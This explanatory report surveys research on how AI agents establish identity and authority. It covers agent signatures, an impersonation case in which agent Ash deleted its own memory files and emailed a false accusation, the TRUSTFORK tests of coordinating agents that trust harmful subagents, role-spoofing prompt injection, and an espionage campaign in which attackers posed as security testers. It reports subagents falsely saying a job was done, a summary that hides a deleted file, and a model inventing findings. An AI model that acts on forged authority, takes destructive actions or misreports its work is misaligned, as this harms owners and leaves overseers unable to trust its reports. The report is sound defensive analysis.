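Agents that identify themselves may also get worse treatment. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots, the controls fully stopped only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of bots. The other six agents finished their tasks. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent signed its requests and still got stuck at Turnstile, which 14 of the 16 agent setups passed. Companies have little reason to sign their agents' requests unless websites give signed agents better access than unsigned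 ones.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key sent the request, but not that the operator is honest, because a criminal can also create keys and publish a directory. A website has to decide which operators to trust, and can block a key after abuse. Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a description of their agent, including its purpose and how many requests to expect. A website can count the requests, but it has to rely on the operator's description of the purpose.

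Even a trusted operator's signature does not show what the user wanted. If a prompt injection on a web page misleads an agent into buying the wrong thing, the agent will sign that order as it signs any other. The same is true if a thief takes over the user's account with the agent's operator. A shop can use the signature to decide whether to let an agent browse, but a payment also needs the user's own approval.

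Signatures also make it easier to track who sends what. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how often they visit, without linking each request to a particular sender. Websites using an anonymous system would be less able to trace an abusive request to the company responsible. The IETF working group scheduled 40 minutes for each approach at its July 2026 meeting.

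## Agents that give authority to a displayed name

A website can use a signature to identify the company that runs an agent, but the agent must also identify who is giving it orders. In a chat program, it usually sees a name beside each message, and people can often change their own names. When several agents work together, the one assigning tasks sees a similar label for each of the others. These names and labels are displayed identities, because nothing has verified them.

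Two experiments from 2026 tested what agents do when a displayed identity is false. In one, a researcher used the name of an agent's owner. In the other, researchers changed the model names that a coordinating agent saw when it chose its helpers.

### A borrowed name in two channels

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents in February 2026 and had twenty AI researchers try to break them over two weeks (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, files and other tools. Each agent had a human owner, an email account and its own virtual computer, where it could run commands and edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. The owners and the other researchers talked to the agents mainly on Discord, a chat service.

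In the study's eighth case, a researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash labeled the requests suspicious, refused to cooperate further and referred such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account a number that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash detected that the researcher's number didn't match Chris's and refused.

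Still using the owner's name, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its warnings. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner based on the name and the tone of the messages, without checking further. It began preparing a system shutdown when told to. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher was then able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

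Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), a log of the agents' file changes, dates the takeover to February 11. Ash rewrote its main memory file twice in ten minutes, and the attacker controlled both versions. Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session.

### Why the new channel worked

An account number identifies an owner only if the agent has another number to compare it with. In the original channel, Ash could compare the number with those on earlier messages. The researcher's account kept the same number in the private channel, but Ash no longer had those messages to compare it with.

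In another conversation, Ash wrote that it keeps only what is in its memory files from one session to the next. OpenClaw loads a long-term memory file in private conversations, so a note about the suspicious account could in principle have reached the new channel. However, Shapira and colleagues found that memory between sessions was fairly unreliable during the study.

A login gate that uses the risk formula requires more proof when history is missing. With Ash, the new channel removed the evidence against the impostor, and the missing history didn't prompt an extra check.

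After the two weeks, one researcher used the same impersonation again. She told Ash about an invented emergency and asked it to warn as many people as possible about the supposed culprit. Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list, and several participants contacted her about it within minutes.

The researchers gave these agents more freedom than OpenClaw's developers advise. In a later web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues add that their setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendation against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. The case is therefore weak evidence about a personal assistant that only its owner can message, but it is more relevant to a company that lets customers or a whole department talk to one agent.

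### Impersonations that failed

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study can't provide a success rate, because Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt. They wanted to show that agents can be fooled this way, and one example is enough for that. Estimating how often it happens would take repeated trials under fixed conditions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach with simulated users, testing whether an agent can sort conflicting instructions by each user's role and control access to a sensitive resource.

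Fake marks of authority also failed when one researcher sent an agent text formatted to look like system commands and administrator overrides. This is a simple technique related to the fake user messages that attackers place in an agent's input. The agent dismissed the tags as ordinary text with no connection to real privileges in more than 14 variations of the attack.

This resistance may have had little to do with checking identity. The researcher combined the tags with requests for restricted material, such as instructions for starting a car without its key, which an agent can refuse no matter who is asking. But an owner is entitled to delete an agent's files, so the right response to a deletion request depends on who sent it, and a false name can do much more damage.

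In another failed attempt, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over his email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to follow his instructions, but they checked his story by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. The account's user replied that he was still their creator, and both agents accepted this as proof, even though an impostor would have given the same answer. The agents then agreed with each other, but this added no evidence because both relied on the same account.

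*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes a similar weakness in conversations with a single model. A model can correctly answer that it has no way to verify a user's claim to be its developer. If the user then asks the model to test the claim by questioning them, it may treat the claim as established without any authenticated evidence. The paper does not show that anyone got past a system's access controls.

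### What an account number can fix

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting both the owner's name and permanent Discord number in the agent's standing instructions. The agent could then compare the sender's number with the owner's in every channel, including new ones. This would address the weakness the researcher used against Ash.

The remedy works on Discord because the service attaches the number to each message and the sender can't choose it. Other platforms may not provide an equivalent, or may not show it to the agent. An agent that also reads email, text messages and shared documents would need a reliable identifier for the owner on each one, and a rule for cases where none exists. Otherwise an impostor could switch to the platform with the weakest identifier, much as the researcher switched channels.

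The owner's number was stored in the agents' instructions, which the agents could edit, so anyone who persuaded an agent once could have it replace that number with their own. A safer design would keep the number in a file that the agent can read but not change. It would also have ordinary software make the comparison, since a model might skip it.

An account number also identifies an account, not the person using it. If someone steals the owner's Discord account, every message the thief sends carries the correct number. Doug and Mira faced this possibility and could investigate it only by sending questions to that same account. As with an infected computer, confirmation has to come from somewhere the thief doesn't control.

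### Choosing helpers by their labels

While Ash had to judge a person, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent judges other agents. In its set of tests, called TRUSTFORK, a coordinating agent receives a task and divides it among four *subagents*, which do the work and report back. The coordinating agent can't change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorized.

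One of the four subagents has a hidden harmful goal, and the other three try to help the user. Depending on the task, the harmful subagent ignores danger, pursues an attacker's aim or tries to gain more control. The threats include web pages with hidden instructions, poisoned memory files and malicious *skills*, which are add-ons that teach an agent a particular job.

The coordinating agent sees a label for each subagent, and the researchers could change the label without changing the model behind it. They used seven kinds of display:

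- no identity at all
- true model names, or names exchanged between two subagents
- true or reversed labels for whether each model was a top model or a cheaper one
- true or reversed labels for whether each model came from the coordinating agent's own *family*, meaning the same developer's line of models

They combined these displays with the three harmful goals and three rules on how many subagents to consult. This gave them 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios, or 1,890 tasks. They ran the tasks on 16 systems, each pairing one of eight models with one of three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries messages between agents. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the coordinating agent consulted the required number of subagents.

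### What the 72% measures

The main failure in the study is acting on the risky subagent's response although other evidence from the subagents contradicted it. Acting can mean adopting its advice or letting it carry out the work. The failure rate for each system is

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{runs with a contradiction in which the risky subagent still prevailed}}{\text{all runs with a contradiction}}$$

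In one run, the user asked for documentation of an installed skill that contained hidden instructions. The coordinating agent gave the risky subagent permission to edit the files and asked another subagent to review the result. The reviewer warned that the hidden instructions still worked. The coordinating agent passed the warning to the risky subagent, which left the instructions in place and reported that the job was done. The labels in this run were accurate, so the failure doesn't depend on a forged name.

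The average failure rate across the 16 systems was 72.0%, ranging from 48.0% to 100.0%. This average weights each system equally, regardless of how many contradictions it encountered. The same model's failure rate could also vary widely between harnesses. Minimax-M3 failed in 77.7% of these runs under OpenCode, 65.3% under Pi and 48.0% under OpenClaw.

The 72.0% rate is based on far fewer than the 27,826 valid runs. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs, or 2.7% of the total, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. If these are the failures counted in the 72.0%, only about 1,050 runs contained a relevant contradiction, an average of 66 per system. The 100% rate for one system could then be based on a few dozen runs or fewer. But Mao and colleagues also report that evidence contradicted at least one response in about a quarter to a half of OpenCode tasks, which would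 be thousands of runs. Many of those contradictions may have concerned a different subagent, or the 72.0% may use a stricter test.

The definition also doesn't require the contradiction to arrive before the action. In one run the paper lists as an example of this failure, the subagent deleted a file before the contradicting evidence appeared. Some of the 72.0% may therefore be warnings that came too late rather than warnings the coordinating agent overruled.

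A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each run contained the failure. Its judgements agreed with those of human experts on 92.7% of the 96 runs compared. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72.

The correction matters because most runs did not contain the failure, and those are easy to agree on. The two figures imply that the judge and the experts each found the failure in about 15 of the 96 runs. They disagreed on seven runs, so both would have found it in only 11 or 12. The judge is accurate enough to show that the failure is common when subagents disagree, but not accurate enough for small differences between systems to mean much.

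Systems that did little damage could still fail often by this measure. Under OpenCode, the two Kimi models had the highest failure rates, at 92.0% and 100.0%, but a test of final damage alone would have ranked them safest because they left the least harm at the end of their runs.

### Swapped labels changed who got the work

The labels had the largest effect when the researchers reversed the family labels, so that outsiders appeared to be relatives of the coordinating agent and relatives appeared to be outsiders. This result covers the eight OpenCode systems.

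| What happened to the risky subagent | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent obtained its response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| It received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response decided what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The near tripling in the first row is the study's most striking result about labels, but it calls for caution. If a coordinating agent gave the risky subagent work in 62.3% of tasks, it would normally have received the subagent's response in more than 25.9% of them. The first row may cover fewer tasks or count only responses that turned out to be dangerous. The other rows show smaller increases of about 7 to 15 percentage points.

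Part of the difference between true and reversed labels may also come from the models behind them. Each version of a task had a fixed set of models behind its four labels, and in the examples that Mao and colleagues give, that set changed when the labels did. A stricter test would run each task twice with the same four models and change only the labels.

True labels had an effect too. When the four subagents came from different families, the coordinating agent gave the one from its own family a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split. An attacker who can relabel a subagent as a member of the coordinating agent's family could exploit this preference.

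### Safer answers rarely decided the outcome

Consulting more subagents gave the coordinating agent more chances to receive a good answer, but it often didn't act on one. Among OpenCode tasks in which some response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% and decided the outcome in only 25.0%. A safer response therefore decided the outcome in about 30% of the tasks where one was available (25 divided by 84). These percentages exclude tasks in which no subagent recommended anything dangerous, so they do not describe ordinary work.

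When the researchers required the coordinating agent to consult all four subagents, it adopted unsafe claims in 33.5% of tasks that contained an unsafe response, down from 63.8% when it could choose how many to ask. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread to the final result fell by only five percentage points. The extra responses often supported the risky subagent. Evidence in its favor appeared in 64.5% of these tasks, up from 39.0%, and evidence against it appeared in 35.2%, up from 16.2%.

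A correction was much more useful before the first action than after it. When all four subagents were consulted, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the coordinating agent changed course before acting, and in 56.5% if it did so afterward. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

The source of the correction may also matter. After one subagent from another family contradicted the risky response, the coordinating agent still preferred that response in 3.3% of tasks, compared with 24.0% after a contradiction from its own family. However, the coordinating agent had more often consulted the risky subagent first in the own-family group, so it may already have favored that subagent before the correction.

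The harness affects how much evidence the coordinating agent gets. A safer response reached the agent in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and only 20.0% under OpenClaw. Someone who wants a coordinating agent to weigh conflicting reports first needs to check that the harness delivers them.

### Hiding names and proving them

Mao and colleagues tested three defenses. The first hides each subagent's identity behind a neutral letter and removes model names from its responses. The second, *attestation*, keeps the names and proves that each subagent runs the model named on its label. The third requires a subagent to check current evidence before every change.

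Earlier research gave some support for hiding names. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied agents that exchange answers to a question and then combine them. The agents tended to adopt another agent's view uncritically or, less often, to stick to their own. Removing the identity markers reduced this bias, because an agent could no longer tell its own earlier answer from another agent's. Those agents were only debating, whereas a coordinating agent in TRUSTFORK also decides who may change files.

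The researchers tested the defenses with only one coordinating model, Minimax-M3, in all three harnesses. They used eight scores in each harness, covering problems such as missed risks, late checks and incomplete work, so each defense could improve up to 24 scores. The table also shows the score for harm remaining at the end, from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

| | No defense | Hiding names | Attesting names | Checking first |
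|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores improved, out of 24 | – | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| Final harm, OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| Final harm, OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Final harm, Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding names helped most consistently, improving the score for missing security risks by 6.2 to 9.1 points in all three harnesses. But final harm rose slightly in two of them, so better decisions along the way did not reliably lead to a safer result. Hiding names also increased the average task time under OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds.

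Attestation raised final harm in every harness, although the increase under OpenClaw was only 0.2 points. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the label and makes it more credible. That explanation is plausible because attestation proves which model is running but not what instructions it has. The risky subagent in these tests is an ordinary model with a harmful goal, so attestation correctly confirms its name without showing whether its advice is safe. The employers who shipped laptops to a laptop farm in Arizona had the same kind of problem, because the laptops' correct location didn't show that the employees were somewhere else.

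None of the defense results include the failure rate that averaged 72.0%, so it is unknown whether a coordinating agent takes contradictions more seriously when it can't see names. Hiding names can't be a complete solution, because the failure also occurred in tasks that showed no identities. In one of these tasks, a subagent followed a hidden instruction on a web page and deleted a file. The subagent assigned to check the work read the same page and carried out the same deletion. The coordinating agent accepted both reports and gave the user a summary that didn't mention the missing file.

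### When a name should decide

Ash needed to know who was asking it to erase its memory, because only an agent's owner may order that. Hiding names would have left Ash with only the tone of the messages to judge by, so the right remedy in that case is proof of identity. But a model's name is poor evidence about whether a particular piece of advice is safe, even when the name is verified. A designer can therefore verify the identities that give someone the right to issue orders, and hide those that would only make an opinion more persuasive.

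The two experiments also suggest different ways to use evidence. Ash refused the impostor when it had the history that exposed the impersonation, so giving it the owner's account number in every channel might have been enough. In TRUSTFORK, the coordinating agent had often received the contrary evidence but acted on the risky response anyway. Stopping the action until someone has resolved the contradiction would probably help more than giving the same model more evidence.

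That requires a check outside the model. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the agents that may deliver a message from those that may approve an action and those that may carry it out. A program at the tool checks the proof of approval. If a subagent reported that the owner wanted a file deleted, the coordinating agent could believe it, but the file would not be deleted until the owner's approval arrived.

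## Language models that judge who is speaking by style and layout

The impostor who took over Ash used a display name, which anyone on Discord can change. A language model also receives labels that outsiders can't change, recording whether each message came from the user, a tool or the developer of the service. Experiments in 2026 found that models often judge the source by the text's style and layout instead, so an agent can mistake instructions in an email or web page for its user's.

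### How a conversation reaches a model

A model reads a conversation as one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that includes the developer's instructions, the user's requests, the model's own replies and any web pages it has fetched. Each message has a *role*, usually system (the developer's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model itself) or tool (anything a tool returns). Developers train models to give system instructions priority over the user's and to treat tool results as information that carries no authority.

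The software that assembles the sequence surrounds each message with *reserved markers*, which are special tokens that only this software can insert. It writes the role after the opening marker. If someone types a marker's characters into an email, the text may look the same on a screen, but the software splits it into several ordinary tokens before the model receives it.

To find out who wrote a passage, a model therefore only has to go back to the last real marker and read the role after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a tiny two-layer model can do this correctly in any conversation up to a chosen length, whatever an attacker inserts. Commercial models are much larger, so they have the capacity to follow the rule, but the proof doesn't show whether training leads them to do so.

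### When style outweighs the label

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internal activity of four open models to see which role the models assigned to each passage. They trained *probes*, small classifiers, to predict the role from the numbers a model computes as it reads. The training data placed each passage of web text in all five roles they studied (the fifth was the model's private reasoning). Because the wording was the same in every role, the probes could learn only from the effect of the markers.

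The researchers then relabeled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. The probes still assigned a probability of 76–88% to "user" and at most 20% to "tool". Because the probes had learned only from markers, their response to style suggests that the models represent "marked as the user" and "sounds like the user" in much the same way. Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*. *Role spoofing* is an attack that exploits it by impersonating the user.

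Role confusion also predicted what an agent would do. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the request the same and varied the text around it. The agent complied in 2% of attempts where the request registered least strongly as the user's words, and in 70% where it registered most strongly. This is a correlation, and the surrounding text may have influenced the agent in other ways, but the link remained when the researchers controlled for the role claimed in the surrounding text.

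The researchers have better evidence that style causes models to misjudge who is speaking from tests involving a different role, the model's own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and then act on it. When the researchers put fabricated reasoning into users' messages, models complied with 61% of the harmful requests. When another model rewrote the same arguments in a different style, compliance fell to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

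### Two tests of a false user

Edelman and colleagues tested newer models on text that imitated the user's style and the layout of a conversation, with ordinary characters that resembled reserved markers. The text was always inside a tool result, with the real markers intact around it.

Their simpler test had 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. In each task, the agent had to look something up and then take one specific action. The inserted text asked for a different task from the same list, so the false user's requests were the same kind as real users' requests. Without inserted text, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time.

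For the other test, the researchers drew more than 100 pairs of tasks per model from the office-work part of AgentDojo. Some of AgentDojo's hostile tasks are so plainly malicious that a model may refuse them no matter who asks. The researchers therefore also had the real user request each hostile task, and compared the two rates:

$$\text{obedience ratio} = \frac{\text{share of hostile tasks done for the false user}}{\text{share of the same tasks done for the real user}}$$

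A ratio of 100% means the false user had as much authority as the real one. Claude Opus 5, for example, carried out 29.7% of the hostile tasks for the false user and 28.6% for the real user, a ratio of 103.6% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Edelman and colleagues doubt that it prefers impostors, because 100% is within the margin of error.

| Model | Simple test: obeyed false user | AgentDojo: obeyed false user | AgentDojo: obeyed real user | Ratio |
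|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | – | – | – |

Most of the difference between Opus 5, at 29.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 61.7%, comes from Opus 5's greater reluctance to do these tasks for anyone. Without the comparison with requests from the real user, Opus 5 would look about twice as resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model to resist noticeably in the simple test, but in AgentDojo it obeyed the false user almost as often as the real one.

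These results assume that nothing filtered the inserted text, which favors the attacker. Software often *escapes* tool results, meaning it rewrites characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't pass for layout. AgentDojo normally does this, but Edelman and colleagues turned it off to test the models rather than the filter.

They also ran a smaller test with escaping on. In AgentDojo's default format, GPT-5.4 still had a ratio of 86.6%, but the researchers found no attack that worked on Opus 5. In another common format, still with escaping, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping can make a large difference, but a company that relies on it has to test its own combination of model and format.

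### Why developers report much lower rates

Anthropic reported far better results for Opus 5 in its July 2026 *system card*, the safety and testing report a developer releases with a model. On 1,130 attacks from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Gray Swan's scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as stealing data or making unauthorized payments, and a model can refuse such a request without working out who made it. In Edelman and colleagues' simple test, most of the false user's requests were ordinary, so the model had little besides the speaker's identity to judge them by. A low success rate for Gray Swan's attacks is good for users, but it doesn't show that a model can tell its user from a web page.

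Anthropic also reports tests with attackers who refine their methods. In a coding test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 scenarios had at least one success. In a browser test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 alone, and none did when Anthropic added two safeguards, one that inspects tool results before the model acts on them and one that blocks dangerous tool calls.

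Newer models do better still on their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. On a larger set of Gray Swan attacks, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2.0% because the two companies used different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Anthropic's set was 20.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

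Edelman and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, so it is unknown how these models would respond to a false user in the simple test. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. This training probably helps against the kinds of attack the attacker produces, but Edelman and colleagues' training experiments suggest that it may not help much against other kinds.

### How training can teach the wrong rule

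In ordinary training data, a message's marker, layout and style always indicate the same speaker. A message from the user has the user's marker, is laid out like a user's message and sounds like a user. A model that relies on any one of these cues will identify the speaker correctly, so training does not favor relying on the real marker over the other two.

The tiny model in Edelman and colleagues' proof shows this exactly. In simplified form, it identifies the speaker with a score:

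$$z = (1-w)\,C + w\,r$$

- $z$ is the score. The model picks "user" if it is positive and "tool" if it is negative.
- $C$ measures style. For each nearby word, the model takes the logarithm of how common the word is in users' messages divided by how common it is in tool results, and $C$ is the average.
- $r$ is +1 if the latest role written after a marker is "user" and −1 if it is "tool".
- $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on layout as opposed to style.

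A separate setting controls whether look-alike markers count when the model looks for $r$. If a conversation contains no look-alikes, this setting doesn't affect anything the model computes, so training on such conversations can't correct a wrong setting.

Suppose a hostile web page, for which the correct answer is "tool", uses words that are on average twice as common in users' messages. Then $C$ is about 0.69.

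| Rule the model has learned | Page imitates style only | Page imitates style and markers |
|---|---|---|
| Style only ($w = 0$) | 0.69, user | 0.69, user |
| Mostly layout ($w = 0.8$), look-alikes count | −0.66, tool | 0.94, user |
| Mostly layout ($w = 0.8$), only real markers count | −0.66, tool | −0.66, tool |

A developer who trains the first model on pages that imitate style might end up with either of the other two models, since both answer correctly on those pages.

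To see which rule training produces, the researchers trained small models on artificial conversations. At first most of the conversations had no markers and the rest had look-alike markers, much as raw internet text might. After further training with real markers, the models judged speakers by style. The researchers then trained them on messages that imitated another speaker's style. The models learned to resist these messages but became vulnerable to imitated markers, which had not fooled them before. Text that imitated both style and markers fooled them before and after this last round of training.

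Resistance to one kind of imitation also carried over poorly to the other in a full-sized model. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba that both kinds fooled every time. They trained two versions of it to identify whether a passage came from a tool, one using imitated style and the other using imitated markers. The table shows how often each version was correct on kinds of imitation it had not seen in training.

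| Test | Original model | Trained on imitated style | Trained on imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitated style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

A developer could train a model on both kinds at once, but this experiment didn't include that. Edelman and colleagues accept that such training might stop the attacks they studied, but they expect other imitations to appear.

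Commercial models rely on the cues to different degrees. When Edelman and colleagues asked models about the source of passages in prepared conversations, misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but look-alike markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to style than to markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they are only a rough guide to any one model.

Ye and colleagues raise a broader objection to training models on known attacks. A model that can't identify who is speaking can only block attacks by treating certain kinds of request as suspicious, whoever makes them. An agent trained to treat all file uploads as suspicious, for instance, will also resist its owner's legitimate ones.

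### Comparing the model's judgement with the record

The software that assembles a conversation can always identify the source of each message. If it could also detect which speaker the model attributes a message to, a mismatch between the two would reveal impersonation.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect the attack by asking the model who had written the text. In 1,000 attacked conversations, the two open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, always attributed the inserted text to someone other than the tool. In 1,000 clean conversations, they never misattributed the tool's text. But when the inserted text also told the model how to answer such questions, detection fell to 25% for Qwen and to zero for Gemma.

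The researchers then use a probe like those of Ye and colleagues to read the answer from the model's internal activity. The probe estimates whether the model is treating each token in a tool result as tool output. The detector raises an alarm if the probe gives even one token too high a score for being someone else's words, so an attacker can't hide a short command in a long, harmless page.

The probes worked best when their training conversations consisted of random tokens in the correct layout, which left no style to learn from. Although the training included no attacks, the detector flagged all 1,000 attacked conversations for both models, even with the added instruction, and none of the clean ones.

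A wider test used about 2,150 clean runs and several thousand attacks, leaving out attacks that had failed against the model eight times in a row. The detector caught more than 99% of the attacks without a false alarm, and did better than probes trained directly on examples of attacks. However, the researchers took these error rates from the test results, and a threshold fixed in advance might do slightly worse. Even with no false alarms in 2,150 runs, the true rate could be about one in 700, enough for a busy agent to raise a false alarm every day.

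*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) had much weaker results with a related method, which measured how strongly inserted text registered as *system* instructions in a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Its scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless text. It averaged over up to 16 tokens and read a single layer, whereas Edelman and colleagues took the highest-scoring token and read every layer. Edelman's team also trained on whole conversations. When they trained probes on single messages, as Ye and colleagues had, even the best of more than 100 versions did worse. The method's results evidently depend on such choices, and other teams have yet to show that the near-perfect results carry over to other models.

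The detector also has limits that better training would not remove. It recognizes only impersonation, so it would miss a web page that persuades an agent without posing as anyone. It would also miss a real user who lies about their purpose, because the speaker the model perceives would match the one on record. Running it requires access to a model's internal activity, which most companies that rent a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google don't have. Edelman and colleagues don't report a test against attackers who adjust their text until the probe stops reacting, and a login gate's results against weak imitators were a poor guide to its results against skilled ones.

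### Marking every word

A reserved marker appears only at the beginning and end of a message, while style is present throughout. Several teams have proposed changing the model's design so that the true role is also marked throughout. Edelman and colleagues describe three approaches.

- *Role embeddings* add a signal for the role to every token, rather like printing each speaker's words in a different color. Wu and colleagues proposed a version in 2025, as did Panickssery and Ackerman.
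- Position gaps change the numbers that tell a model where each token stands in the sequence. A jump in the numbering then shows where one message ends and the next begins.
- Separate streams, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2026, feed each role into the model through its own channel instead of mixing them all in one sequence.

An attacker who controls only the text of a web page can't change any of these signals. The teams that developed them report better resistance to prompt injection, but according to Edelman and colleagues, none of the teams tested their design against look-alike markers.

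Making the signal clearer also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. If the color of every word agrees with its style throughout training, a model can still learn to rely on style. Developers would have to include examples in which the two disagree and reward the model for following the color. They would then need to test it on kinds of imitation not seen in training, as Edelman and colleagues did with Qwen.

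## Attackers who posed as security testers

A model that always knew which words came from its user would still have to decide whether to believe them. This is especially hard in computer security, because defenders and intruders ask for the same help. A company that wants to find its own weaknesses may hire a *penetration tester*, who tries to break in with the owner's permission and reports what worked. An intruder looks for the same weaknesses with the same tools but without permission, and the model can't see whether the owner has given it.

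Models take the user's stated purpose into account because they need to help security testers without also helping intruders break in. This context signal is weak because anyone can claim to be a tester in a single sentence, and intruders have good reason to. If intruders and testers make the claim equally often, it doesn't help tell them apart.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model it was helping with defensive tests. They also hid where they were connecting from and kept the model from seeing the whole operation.

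The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But the model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

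Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the detection to Congress in December 2025. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he testified that an automated system triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Anthropic attributes the detection to the sustained nature of the attack. At its peak, the model was making thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.)

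The operators persuaded the model by lying about their purpose, but Anthropic eventually detected them from their pattern of activity. Over the following ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request to find vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. That would also flag every honest tester, but it could still be useful if it led to closer monitoring instead of a refusal.

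Better identification of the speaker would not have helped in the espionage campaign, because the account holders really were the users. They lied about their employer and their purpose, and confirming who was typing would not have exposed those lies, just as a laptop's true location did not show where the employee was. In other cases, the model is wrong about who is speaking. Ash, the agent that erased its own memory, mistook a stranger for its owner, and text that imitates a user can make a model mistake a web page for a user.

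### What outside experts questioned

Security experts criticized how little Anthropic had published. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same group has attacked them. He added that the techniques were familiar and existing tools could detect them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had privately shared indicators with organizations it had information-sharing agreements with.

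Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had actually sped up. Klein partly conceded the point about autonomy, saying that the operation was "not fully automatic" and that the hardest part was building the software that directed the model, which people had done. The 80–90% figure evidently excludes that work. Klein estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

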